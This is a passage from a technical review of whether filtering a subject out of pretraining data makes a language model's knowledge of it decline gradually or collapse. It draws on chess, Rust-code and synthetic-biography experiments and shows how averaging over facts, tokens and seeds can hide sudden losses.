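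These two results are weaker evidence about filtering than the chess experiment, because they compare different facts or topics instead of the same one at different doses. Facts that appear often may also be easier for other reasons. Model size and topic coverage together explained only 60% of the variation across 16 of the models that Smith and colleagues tested.

Researchers who choose the mix of subjects in a training corpus also use smooth curves. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes one widely known method that fits the loss on a domain as an exponential function of a weighted sum of the domains' shares. Another uses a formula with separate exponents for the domain's share and the length of training. Both are meant to predict the loss of mixtures that a developer might want to use, so a good fit there would not rule out a collapse when a domain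 shrinks to a hundredth of its normal share.

### From targets to whole documents

Developers normally remove whole documents, which may not have the same effect as thinning targets. In chess, Marosi and Antal removed whole games that contained a check until a residual share f of 0.1 or 0.03 was left, and compared these models with models whose targets they had thinned to the same share. They measured the delay, which is how much lower the background loss has to be before a model reaches a given level of skill. Filtering games caused 87% as much delay as thinning at f = 0.1 and 78% as much at f = 0.03, so a curve from thinning may slightly overstate what a document filter achieves.

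The delay changed little with model size. From 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters, at competence levels of 0.70 or more, thinning to 10% delayed the skill by 0.29 to 0.49 nats. The delay changed by at most 0.03 nats for each tenfold increase in size. This makes it more plausible that a curve traced on small models also holds for larger ones, at least for a rule of chess.

A score based on ranking alone would miss a large loss in the models trained only on games without a check. These models ranked legal replies almost as well as fully trained ones, but at the first check of a new game, the 64-million-parameter model gave legal moves only 51% of its probability, compared with 91% for the fully trained model.

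Marosi and Antal filtered documents on astronomy, documents with Rust code and documents in Chinese out of web text. They measured term accuracy, the share of tokens requiring domain knowledge for which the model's first choice is correct. Each token is marked right or wrong, but the score averages over many tokens of different difficulty. The table shows models with 300 million parameters, trained without any of the documents that the researchers' labels identified.

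| Domain | Term accuracy, unfiltered | Term accuracy, f = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 45.9% | 33.4% |
| Rust | 69.9% | 45.3% |
| Chinese | 42.7% | 34.1% |

Even when the nominal residual share was zero, the filtered models kept about two thirds to four fifths of the accuracy. Some of this remaining accuracy may come from documents that the labels missed, and some from the test documents themselves, which can introduce a term and then repeat it. The rest would be corpus support. The filters were also specific, since removing one domain shifted the learning of the other two by no more than 0.03 nats on average.

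The largest document-filtering experiment filtered Rust text from the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters. About 3% of the Rust text remained, so the model trained on about 259,000 Rust tokens instead of nearly 9 million. The researchers compared it with an unfiltered model at the same background loss. Besides measuring term accuracy, they had both models complete 212 Rust functions, sampled ten answers for each, and checked whether the code compiled and whether it passed hidden tests.

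| Score on Rust, 7 billion parameters | Unfiltered | 3% of Rust text left | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term accuracy | 76% | 52% | 32% |
| Code that compiles | 45% | 18% | 61% |
| Code that passes the tests | 7.3% | 3.8% | 48% |

Compiling is a stricter test than predicting single terms because it requires many correct choices at once, which would explain the larger relative fall. Suppose a function compiles only if the model gets ten Rust-specific choices right, each with the same probability. A compile rate of 45% then requires a probability of about 92% per choice, and a rate of 18% requires about 84%. A drop of 8 percentage points per choice would therefore reduce the compile rate by three fifths.

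The pattern does not extend to the strictest score. Passing the tests requires code that compiles and works correctly, yet the pass rate fell by a smaller proportion than the compile rate. The pass rates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 5.0% to 9.9% for the unfiltered model and 2.5% to 5.1% for the filtered one, so the true relative fall could be larger. It is also possible that the few functions either model solved were simple and needed little Rust.

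The filtered model's loss on Rust documents was 0.57 nats per token higher, which divides the probability of a typical token by about 1.8. Over ten tokens, that compounds to a factor of about 300. The compile rate fell by a factor of only 2.5, because many different programs compile and the model does not have to reproduce any particular one. The experiment used only two doses, so none of these Rust scores can show whether the decline from one dose to the other was gradual.

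## When is the threshold real?

Marosi and Antal found that skill at answering a check declined smoothly on a scale with no floor. Other experiments have found sudden changes, some of which remain after researchers replace exact match with a continuous score. Researchers have proposed two causes for sudden changes in what a model has learned. A model with limited capacity may fail to learn a rare subject at all, or it may forget a fact before seeing it again in training.

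### Biographies mixed into web text

The most direct evidence comes from Gu et al. (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (not the Gu who led the work on *OLMES*). They trained language models on web text mixed with synthetic biographies of invented people. Each biography states facts, such as a person's date of birth, university and employer, that a model could not work out from the rest of the training text. The dose is the mixing ratio, r, the share of the training text made up of biographies. The score is the percentage of facts the model reproduces exactly, and guessing would score about 0.44%.

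With 70 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero at every ratio r up to 0.25 and rose only above 0.3. With 410 million parameters, it was near zero up to 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. These ratios do not show how the threshold depends on model size, because a model learns each biography separately. The frequency of a single biography depends on both r and the number of biographies.

To compare this with filtering, we can convert mixing ratios into residual shares. At ratio r, the training text contains r/(1 − r) biography tokens for every token of web text. This is 0.67 at a ratio of 0.4 and 0.43 at a ratio of 0.3, so lowering the ratio from 0.4 to 0.3 leaves a residual share of 0.64. If only these proportions matter, a filter that removed just 36% of the biographies would take the larger model from 80% to almost nothing.

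Longer training did not help the small model. At a ratio of 0.2, it was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still learned almost none of them. For these facts, their share of the training text mattered more than the number of times each one appeared. The number of appearances seemed to matter more for behaviours planted by an attacker.

The exact-match scores alone could not establish a real threshold. The biographies share the same structure and appear equally often, so they resemble the uniform test described earlier, where greedy exact match collapses even if the correct answers lose probability gradually. But Gu et al. report that the transition also appears in validation loss, which has no cut-off between right and wrong. The 3,000 encounters are also evidence against a pure scoring artifact, because if each one had made the correct answer permanently a little more probable,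 the model should eventually have passed any cut-off.

### How limited capacity can produce a jump

Gu et al. attribute the jump to how a model allocates its capacity, the amount of information it can store. Training reduces total loss, so a well-trained model uses its capacity where it reduces that loss most. The problem resembles packing a knapsack of fixed size with the most valuable items.

A simplified version of the argument shows where the threshold comes from. Let M be the model's capacity, and suppose that its loss per token of web text is C + A·M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. Each additional unit of capacity spent on web text then lowers this loss by

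α·A·M^(−α−1).

The gain shrinks as M grows, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. Suppose that a biography takes s units of capacity to store, appears ν times per token of web text, and saves g nats of loss each time it appears if the model has stored it. Storing the biography saves ν·g nats per token of web text. Spending the same s units on web text saves s·α·A·M^(−α−1). The biography is therefore worth storing only if

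ν·g > s·α·A·M^(−α−1).

Storing half of the biography costs half as much and saves half as much, so the comparison comes out the same. Below the threshold, the best use of the capacity is to store none of it. The frequency at which a biography becomes worth storing is

ν* = (s·α·A/g)·M^(−(α+1)).

Because all the biographies appear equally often, they all reach this frequency at the same mixing ratio. That is why accuracy can jump.

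The jump happens over a range of frequencies, because as the model stores more biographies, it has less capacity left for web text, and each remaining unit becomes more valuable there. If storing all the biographies would take a fraction c of the capacity, the model starts storing them at frequency ν* and has stored them all at (1 − c)^(−(α+1)) times that frequency. With α = 0.3, that factor is 1.15 if the biographies need a tenth of the capacity and 2.5 if they need half. The transition is therefore sharpest when the subject would take up little of the model's capacity, as most subjects that a developer wants to filter would.

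A continuous score would show this threshold clearly. Suppose there are 200 equally common birth cities. A model that has stored nothing about a person gives the right city a probability of 1/200, a log-likelihood of −5.3. Once it has stored the fact, the log-likelihood is close to 0. By contrast, under Marosi and Antal's formula without any corpus support, the log odds fall by only 0.44 when the ratio is cut from 0.4 to 0.3. Changing the metric would not turn either of these curves into the other.

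Whether a jump appears depends on which text the loss covers. In this theory, the loss on the biographies jumps at the threshold. The total loss on the mixture would bend there without jumping, because at that point using capacity for biographies lowers it as much as using the same capacity for web text. The loss on web text should rise slightly as the model starts to store biographies. A researcher could test the theory by looking for that increase, which a scoring artifact would not produce.

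The theory makes two simplifying assumptions that may not hold for real subjects. The first is that the web text and the biographies share no knowledge. This is reasonable for invented people but not for medicine, where ordinary text already contains much of the vocabulary and many of the better-known facts. The second is that the learner always makes the best use of its capacity. In actual training, a model may store some facts that are not worth the space and miss others that are.

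### Larger models and lower thresholds

If capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the formula for ν* implies that the threshold frequency is a power law in model size. Gu et al. report such a power law for the critical mixing ratio and conclude that a mixture suited to a large model may not suit a small one.

The exponent, α + 1, is greater than 1, so the threshold falls faster than the model grows. With α = 0.3, a model ten times as large has a threshold about 20 times lower, and a model a hundred times as large has one about 400 times lower. If a filter leaves each fact at a tenth of the threshold frequency for a 70-million-parameter model, that model learns none of the facts, and a developer might consider the remaining text safe. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the same facts would be at about 40 times the threshold.

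To test the relation outside synthetic data, Gu et al. used PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works of varying popularity. Wikipedia page views stand in for how often an entity appears in training text, which is hard to count directly. Larger models could answer questions about less popular entities, and the minimum popularity they needed fell roughly as a power law with model size.

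This result supports the power law more than it supports the jump, because a gradual improvement would produce the same pattern. Suppose that the log odds of recalling a fact are

a·ln M + b·ln ν + constant,

which resembles the S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues found for scholarly references. If a researcher counts a fact as known once its log odds pass some fixed level, the frequency needed to reach that level is proportional to M^(−a/b). That is also a power law, although recall improves smoothly and nothing happens at the threshold except that it crosses a line the researcher chose. Page views are also an imperfect measure of training frequency, since people may often look up a subject that few documents discuss.

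### Forgetting between encounters

A model could also fail to learn a rare fact because it keeps forgetting it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this process step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They continued pretraining saved versions of OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the usual data. They added passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars, so that the models could not have seen the facts before.

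Some passages appeared once during training, while others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase. After each step, the researchers measured the log-probability the model assigned to short phrases from the passages. Of the 1,800 test items, some repeated a sentence from the passage, some reworded it, and some required the model to combine several sentences.

The log-probability rose soon after each encounter and then declined until the next one. Chang and colleagues conclude that models learn facts by accumulating many small gains, each of which partly fades. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each encounter than the smaller one, but versions trained on more text did not gain more than earlier versions. Word-for-word repetition produced larger gains than paraphrase, but the gains from repetition faded faster, and 2,000 steps into the experiment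 the log-probability was similar for both.

The share of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps since the last encounter, so each doubling of the steps removed about the same share of the original gain. Extending this line gives the number of steps after which none of the gain would be left. Chang and colleagues infer that there is a "learnability threshold" for the interval between encounters. If the interval is longer than this threshold, the gain is gone before the next encounter, and the fact never becomes one of the model's likely outputs, however long the training lasts.

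They present this as a hypothesis. They repeated every passage at 100-step intervals, so they never compared intervals shorter and longer than the threshold. They add that the real threshold may differ from their estimate and probably varies with the kind of fact, for example with how many related facts the training text contains. The number of related facts resembles corpus support.

If the hypothesis is right, filtering could push a fact past the threshold, because leaving only a share f of the fact's occurrences makes the average interval between them 1/f times as long. But this need not cause a sudden drop in log-likelihood. Suppose each occurrence raises the fact's log-probability by the same amount, and this gain then fades linearly with the logarithm of time, reaching zero after 10,000 steps. Suppose also that the fact appears every 100 steps in unfiltered training. The table gives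 the accumulated gain just before the next occurrence, after long training, as a multiple of the initial gain from one occurrence.

| Residual share f | Steps between encounters | Accumulated gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.86 |
| 0.04 | 2,500 | 0.26 |
| 0.02 | 5,000 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0 |

If each encounter adds half a nat, the unfiltered model has gained about 5.3 nats, and the model at f = 0.1 has gained 0.4. Nearly all of the knowledge disappears well before the threshold at f = 0.01, and the last cut removes only 0.04 nats. Forgetting therefore sets a dose below which nothing accumulates, but the log-likelihood falls gradually as the dose approaches it. Exact match could still drop suddenly at some higher dose, where a competing answer becomes more likely than the correct one, but that threshold would only be apparent.

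The same model of forgetting shows why longer training might not help. Once old gains fade as fast as new ones arrive, the log-probability stops rising, no matter how many encounters there are in total. So forgetting could explain why the small model learned so little from 3,000 encounters with each biography, even if its capacity was not the limit. Forgetting explains the jump in validation loss less well, because the accumulated gain in the table changes smoothly with f.

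Forgetting also depends on the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes in one step. When Chang and colleagues reduced it from 2,048 to 128, the estimated time to complete forgetting, measured in training tokens, became dozens of times shorter. A small experiment with small batches might therefore show a model failing to learn a fact at a residual share where a developer's full-scale model would still learn it.

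### Tipping points that remain under continuous scores

An earlier paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, claimed real thresholds in overall training progress, rather than in the amount of text on one subject. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested saved versions about every 43 billion tokens and plotted each one's scores against its pretraining loss, the average prediction error on the training text.

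On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. These four were two exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and two sets of mathematical word problems. Models of different sizes with the same loss had almost the same scores, so the threshold depended on the loss and not on size alone.

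To test whether accuracy had created the tipping point, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score. Both continuous scores became better than guessing only once the loss had fallen below about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but the researchers argue that this improvement did not reflect knowledge. Lower Brier scores are better, and a model that has learned nothing about the questions can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 on these exams by giving all four options a probability of 25% instead of always giving option A a probability of 1.

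These results show that a tipping point can remain under a continuous score, but neither score is a raw log-likelihood. The guessing levels of 25% and 0.75 imply that the probabilities were normalized to add up to 1 over the four options. The correct answers could therefore have become steadily more probable long before the tipping point without improving either score, as long as the wrong answers did too.

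Xia and colleagues found that perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a piece of text, improved smoothly for the correct options on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. It also improved for the incorrect options, and the two diverged only towards the end of training. Du and colleagues reply that perplexity is the wrong measure for a multiple-choice test, which should show whether a model can tell correct options from incorrect ones. That is a fair description of what the test measures, but a dose-response curve is meant to show whether the text left after filtering taught the model anything. By that standard, a late divergence between options does not show that learning was sudden.

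Learning the answer format could also explain part of the tipping point, as it explained the late rise in OLMo-7B-0424's letter score on MMLU. However, Du and colleagues point out that RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt format, improved from the start. They attribute the difference to difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires the model to know it. Learning the format therefore probably does not explain the whole effect. Even so, the scores changed slope at the tipping point without jumping. The experiment also varied how far training had progressed on a fixed corpus, so it provides little evidence about what happens when one subject is removed.

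### Why biographies jump and replies to check do not

This leaves the biographies as the best case for a real threshold and the chess experiments as the best case for a gradual decline. A model can learn something about replying to check from the rest of a chess game, but it can't learn an invented person's birthday from web text. This difference in corpus support doesn't explain the jump in the biography results, however, because Marosi and Antal's formula gives a smooth decline even without corpus support.

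The capacity needed for storage is a more likely explanation. Replying to check is a single rule that a model, once it has stored it, can use for about 7% of all moves. Even when an experimenter keeps only 1% of the check targets, they still make up 0.07% of the total. Each biography has to be stored separately. If 300,000 biographies together make up a quarter of the training text, each accounts for about 0.00008% of it, roughly 800 times less than the check targets at their lowest nonzero dose. The chess experiments may never have reached a dose low enough that the rule was not worth storing.

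If so, the two findings can both be correct, because they concern different steps in learning. Marosi and Antal's formula assumes the model has an internal representation of a chess position, and describes how the model's confidence in a legal reply falls with fewer targets. Capacity allocation determines whether the model forms that representation. The smooth formula would then apply above the threshold and fail below it, where the model stops representing the subject. This is a conjecture, because no published curve follows one subject through both ranges.

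Whether knowledge declines gradually or collapses may depend less on whether it is a skill or a fact than on how often it is useful relative to the space it takes. Gu et al. report transitions on reasoning tasks as well as biographies, so collapse is not limited to facts. Marosi and Antal's largest experiment tested facts, the names of capital cities, and its one intermediate dose agreed with the smooth formula. But capitals are common facts, and the dose left 30% of the targets in place, so the experiment probably stayed well above any threshold.

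The thresholds for the biographies came at ratios of 25% to 40% of all training text, far above what a filter would leave. They may still matter for filtering, because the theory depends on the frequency of each fact and not on the total share. Suppose that a narrow subject makes up 0.2% of the training text and consists of 1,000 equally common facts. Each fact then accounts for 0.0002% of the text, more than twice as much as one of the 300,000 biographies at the 25% ratio. A filter that left a tenth of the text on the subject would reduce each fact to about a quarter of a biography's frequency. For a small model, that reduction could cross a threshold even though the subject was always a tiny part of the corpus.

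The same filter might not be strong enough to reach the threshold in a large model. The models that Gu et al. used for the biographies had at most a few hundred million parameters, and the power law implies a much lower threshold for models of the size that developers release. A gradual curve down to f = 0.01 in a large model therefore does not rule out a collapse at a lower dose, and a collapse in a small model does not show that a larger one would fail to learn the facts at the same dose. Model size may matter more for facts that need their own storage than for replies to check, where the delay caused by thinning hardly changed between 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters.

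The biographies also all appeared equally often, which is artificial and favours a sudden collapse. In medicine or biology, some facts appear thousands of times as often as others. As a filter reduces f, the rarest facts would fall below the threshold first and the most common ones last. The average score could then decline gradually even if the model lost each fact all at once.

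## Can a smooth average hide a real collapse?

A gradual curve can consist entirely of sudden losses if different facts disappear at different doses. Averaging turns the jumps in individual answers into a gradual change, which is the reverse of the error that exact match causes. Using a continuous score doesn't prevent this, because experimenters average those scores too, over facts, the tokens of a text and sometimes training runs.

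### Averaging over facts

Suppose the removed domain consists of 1,000 facts, and a model knows each one only if the number of residual documents reaches that fact's own threshold. (Limited capacity is one reason why a single fact might have a threshold.) The thresholds run from 1 to 1,000 documents, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. A model that knows a fact gives the answer a log-likelihood of −0.1, and a model that doesn't gives it −5.1. With n residual documents, the share of facts that the model knows is

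log₁₀(n)/3.

The table compares this domain with another in which every fact has a threshold of 50 documents.

| Residual documents | Facts known, spread thresholds | Average log-likelihood | Facts known, one threshold | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | −5.1 | 0% | −5.1 |
| 10 | 33% | −3.4 | 0% | −5.1 |
| 100 | 67% | −1.8 | 100% | −0.1 |
| 1,000 | 100% | −0.1 | 100% | −0.1 |

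In both domains, each fact jumps by 5 nats at a single dose. The average also jumps by 5 nats in the domain where all the facts share one threshold. In the domain where the thresholds are spread out, each tenfold increase in the dose takes another third of the facts past their thresholds and adds 1.67 nats to the average, so the curve shows no threshold.

The average of −3.4 at 10 documents corresponds to a probability of about 3%, but the model gives a third of the answers a probability of 90% and the rest 0.6%. Another model could have the same average by giving every answer 3%. If both sample one answer to each question, the first will get about 305 right and the second about 32.

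At any dose, the average curve equals the share of facts whose thresholds lie below that dose. Greedy exact match has the same form, P(Z > t), but its steps come from the scoring rather than from the models. In both cases, the slope of the curve depends on how widely the steps are spread, not on how sharp each one is.

Facts can have very different thresholds even if the model needs the same number of documents to learn each one. If a fact appears in N documents before filtering and the model needs m of them, it loses the fact when f, the share of those documents left after filtering, falls below m/N. If m is 10, the threshold is 0.5 for a fact in 20 documents and 0.001 for a fact in 10,000.

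Measured curves can look like the case where thresholds are spread out. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes 360-million-parameter models trained on text that included invented facts. Multiple-choice accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of times a fact appeared. It rose quickly up to about 300 appearances and levelled off at around 1,000. Facts with different thresholds would produce such a curve, but so would facts that all became gradually more probable.

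### Power laws made of jumps

The idea that a smooth curve can be made up of jumps began as a theory about model size. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to reconcile smooth scaling laws with abilities that seem to appear suddenly. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of pieces, called quanta, that are each learned completely or not at all, and that the model learns the most frequently used ones first.

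Number the quanta from most to least used, and let the k-th be useful for a share p_k of predictions, where p_k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)). Suppose that a model learns a quantum only if the training data contain at least m examples that use it. Among D examples, about D·p_k use the k-th quantum, so the model learns every quantum up to the rank n at which D·p_n = m. This makes n proportional to (D/m)^(1/(α+1)). The avoidable loss that remains comes from the quanta beyond n, whose shares add up to an amount proportional to n^(−α). Therefore

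avoidable loss ∝ D^(−α/(α+1)).

If a filter leaves a share f of such a domain, the avoidable loss on it scales as f^(−α/(α+1)). The model loses each piece of knowledge at a single dose, yet its loss follows the kind of power law used earlier as an example of gradual decline. So the power law that Rathi and Radford found when they added label errors doesn't show that individual medical facts fade gradually.

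Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism on 500 artificial tasks. In each task, a small network had to report whether three particular bits in a string of 100 added up to an odd or even number. The tasks differed in frequency, with α set to 0.4, so a tenfold cut in data should multiply the average loss by about 1.9. The average loss did follow a power law, but the network learned nothing on each task below roughly a certain amount of data. These tasks are all-or-nothing by design, since knowing two of the three bits doesn't help predict the answer. The experiment shows that sudden improvements on individual tasks can add up to a power law, but not that language models learn this way.

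The evidence from language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, which are openly available in different sizes, on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several. If each token depended on one quantum, the losses would form two clusters, but they didn't. Most tokens may depend on many quanta, or there may be no quanta at all. The researchers call discreteness their riskiest assumption and acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. With only one training run per size, even the sharp drops could be noise.

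Later researchers have kept the theory but found problems with it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, that these quanta often don't match any recognizable skill, and that the theory treats skills as independent.

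Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging can smooth out sudden drops in loss. They trained a network on 64 tasks similar to those of Michaud and colleagues. The loss on each task fell sharply, but at different times during training, and the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall on the median task. In another experiment, each task combined two skills, and the loss on one task they tracked fell in two steps with a plateau between them. An intermediate score on a single fact therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model learns it gradually.

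### Averaging over tokens

Held-out loss also averages over tokens, most of which have little to do with the removed domain's facts. If 2% of the tokens in a test text carry the facts, and their loss rises by 3 nats when the model loses those facts, the average rises by only

0.02 × 3 = 0.06 nats.

A rise of 3 nats in loss makes each fact-bearing token 20 times less probable, while an average rise of 0.06 nats looks like a 6% fall in the probability of a typical token. Averaging over all tokens shrinks the jump but doesn't smooth it. If the loss on all the facts jumps between two neighbouring doses, the average curve still has a step there, but the step takes up only 3% of the height of an axis that runs from 2 to 4 nats, so an experimenter could easily mistake it for noise.

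*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024) identifies the same problem in tests of how well models use long documents. It proposes a score that focuses on key tokens, which it finds by comparing a model's predictions with a long and a short context. A filtering experiment could instead select the tokens that a model trained on unfiltered data predicts much better than one that never saw the filtered material. The experimenter should then measure other models' loss on those tokens, because using the same two models to select and score the tokens would exaggerate the difference between them.

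Even the loss on one token can depend on several skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for abrupt learning within such losses. Training moves a model's parameters in many directions. The paper's method, POLCA, estimates how much of the change in each token's loss comes from movement in each of a chosen set of directions. It then groups tokens whose losses change at similar times because of movement in the same direction.

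The researchers tested POLCA on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require the model to carry a 1 from the previous column. When the researchers grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched digit positions, and digits with a carry made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, they made up 97% of one group. About 36% of the POLCA groups, and none of the groups based on ordinary loss, had what the researchers call a hidden breakthrough, which began after the average loss had levelled off.

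Kangaslahti and colleagues define the start of a breakthrough as the moment when a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a moment, so the 36% measures when the changes happened, not how abrupt they were. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, they also found groups that matched grammatical constructions and changed suddenly while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. Some groups moved in opposite directions, so their changes would partly cancel in an average. Both models are small, and the experiments followed training over time instead of varying the dose. The results make hidden jumps in a dose-response curve more plausible but don't demonstrate them.

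### Averaging over seeds

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different models, because a random seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models that differed only in their seeds. (This Zhao is not the one who wrote about latent scores.) They argue that some abilities have no fixed threshold. Each run either learns the ability or doesn't, and the chance of learning it rises gradually with scale.

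In one experiment, small models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40 digits. They trained 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, accuracy on exact match formed two clusters, one of successful runs and one of failed runs. To check whether the metric had created these clusters, the researchers used a continuous error score:

error = average over sequences of the largest loss on any token in the sequence.

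One study used the largest loss on any digit, because errors are rare and an average over all the digits would hide them. The training runs still fell into two clusters. As the models grew, the most common accuracy across seeds jumped at a certain size, while the mean rose more smoothly.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues varied the share of task data, so it is closer to a dose-response curve. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained language model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU training questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

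| MMLU share of the mixture | Accuracy on MMLU across seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | About 25% or more in all runs |

At 10%, the negative log-likelihood also formed more than one cluster, which a statistical test for multiple peaks confirmed (p < 0.001). At 5%, the log-likelihood showed clusters that were not visible in accuracy. By contrast, the loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster.

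However, the low-scoring models scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they hadn't learned the answer format and didn't produce valid answers. Training also started with most of the original model's parameters in place, so the experiment provides little evidence about facts that a model has never learned. It does show that a change in the training mixture can split otherwise identical runs into two groups, and that a continuous score doesn't necessarily remove the split.

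A mean over seeds can also jump. In a third experiment, models trained from scratch learned to turn statements into questions. The training questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one, so the researchers varied the share of other sentences whose structure favours the correct rule. When that share reached 10%, mean accuracy on a test of the correct rule jumped from near 0% to about 80%, although some seeds still followed the wrong rule. Whether the mean jumps depends on how quickly a seed's chance of success changes with the training data.

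The next table uses invented numbers to show a case in which the average changes slowly. A run that learns a certain fact gives it a log-likelihood of −0.1, and a run that fails to learn it gives it −5.1.

| Residual share f | Runs that learn the fact | Mean log-likelihood | Most common log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | 70% | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 40% | −3.1 | −5.1 |
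| 0.03 | 10% | −4.6 | −5.1 |

The mean falls by at most 1.5 nats per step. But an experimenter who trains one model per dose has a 71% chance of seeing a single clean drop of 5 nats. That drop could occur between any two neighbouring doses, most often between 0.3 and 0.1 (34%). About a quarter of the time, the score would rise at some point as the dose fell. Two laboratories could therefore report different thresholds for the same fact, and neither threshold would be a property of the data.

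Michaud and colleagues suggested training several seeds at each model size to see whether the mean loss on a token falls smoothly or learning really is discrete. This example shows that a smooth mean isn't enough to tell whether learning is discrete. A developer also releases one model, not an average of many. At f = 0.1, that model has a 40% chance of knowing the fact almost perfectly, which a mean log-likelihood of −3.1 doesn't show.

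### One cluster or two

An experimenter can check what an average hides by plotting the distribution of scores at each dose, both across facts within one model and across seeds for one fact. If the model loses facts abruptly, the scores should form two clusters with little between them. As the dose falls, facts or runs should move from the high cluster to the low one, while the clusters stay in place. If knowledge fades gradually, there should be a single cluster that moves toward lower scores.

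The choice of scale can also make one cluster look like two. Right-or-wrong scores on single facts always form two clusters, because 0 and 1 are the only values. Probabilities can have a similar effect. Suppose the log odds of 1,000 facts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. About 23% of the facts have probabilities below 0.1 and another 23% have probabilities above 0.9, but only 11% fall between 0.4 and 0.6. A plot of the probabilities would have a peak at each end, even though the log odds have only one peak.

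Differences between questions can hide a real collapse or make a gradual decline look like one. A model that knows nothing about a person gives the right birth month a log-likelihood of about −2.5 (one in 12), well above the −5.3 for a birth city in the earlier example. Mixing many kinds of question can therefore spread out the low cluster until it merges with the high one. Subtracting each fact's score in an unexposed model helps to prevent this. An exam with an easy half and a hard half can show two clusters even if every fact's score falls gradually, but then both clusters shift downward as the dose falls, and few facts move from one to the other.

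Grouping facts by frequency removes one source of spread in their thresholds. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), a study of rare facts in models trained with low-precision numbers, groups invented people by how many times their biographies appear during training. Within such a group, thresholds that depend on frequency should nearly coincide, so a jump could be visible even in the group's average.

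Adding facts takes much less compute than adding seeds, since one model can answer thousands of questions but each seed needs a new training run. A few seeds can easily miss a small cluster of failed runs. If 10% of runs fail at some dose, five seeds will include no failure 59% of the time.

If chance determines which facts each run learns, every run has a cluster of learned facts and a cluster of unlearned ones, but averaging each fact over seeds can merge the two. The distribution over facts should therefore be plotted separately for each run. Marosi and Antal's chess curves pool many positions, so plotting the log odds of each position would show whether skill declines gradually on every position or disappears from some before others.

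## Does a score at chance mean that the knowledge is gone?

At a low enough dose, a right-or-wrong score reaches its floor, which is 25% on four-option questions and zero on exact match. A floor score only sets an upper limit on what the model knows, and that limit can be quite high, so a developer can't conclude from it that the model knows nothing about the subject.

### What a floor score can exclude

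Suppose a filtered model gets 25% on 868 four-option questions, the number that O'Brien and colleagues kept after dropping those with shortcuts. If the questions are a random sample from the subject, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 868) = 1.47 percentage points,

and the 95% interval is about plus or minus 2.9 points. A true score of 27.9% is therefore possible. A model that knows 3.8% of the answers and guesses the rest would get that score, and 3.8% of this test is 33 questions. Partial knowledge is even harder to detect. Ruling out one wrong option raises the expected score on a question only from 25% to 33%, so a model could do this on about a third of the questions and still be within the interval.

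Exact match can detect smaller amounts of knowledge than multiple choice can, because guessing rarely produces a full answer. A model with a true success rate of 0.35% has a probability of (1 − 0.0035)^868, or about 5%, of producing no matches in 868 independent trials. A score of zero is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.35%. To detect a model that knows 0.2% of the answers, an experimenter would need about 1,500 exact-match questions or about 320,000 four-option questions.

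A low average rate can also come from a few queries that the model answers well. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of a harmful output separately for each query, then calculates how likely a user is to encounter a query whose probability is above some limit. If a share s of queries is above the limit, the chance that n new queries include at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s at 0.35%, 200 different queries include one about half of the time. The formula assumes that users' queries are similar to those in the test, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) warns that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

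### Sampling the same question many times

To measure a small probability on a single question, an experimenter can sample many answers to it. If the correct answer has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

An answer with a probability of 0.001 will almost never appear in a single sample, but it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples.

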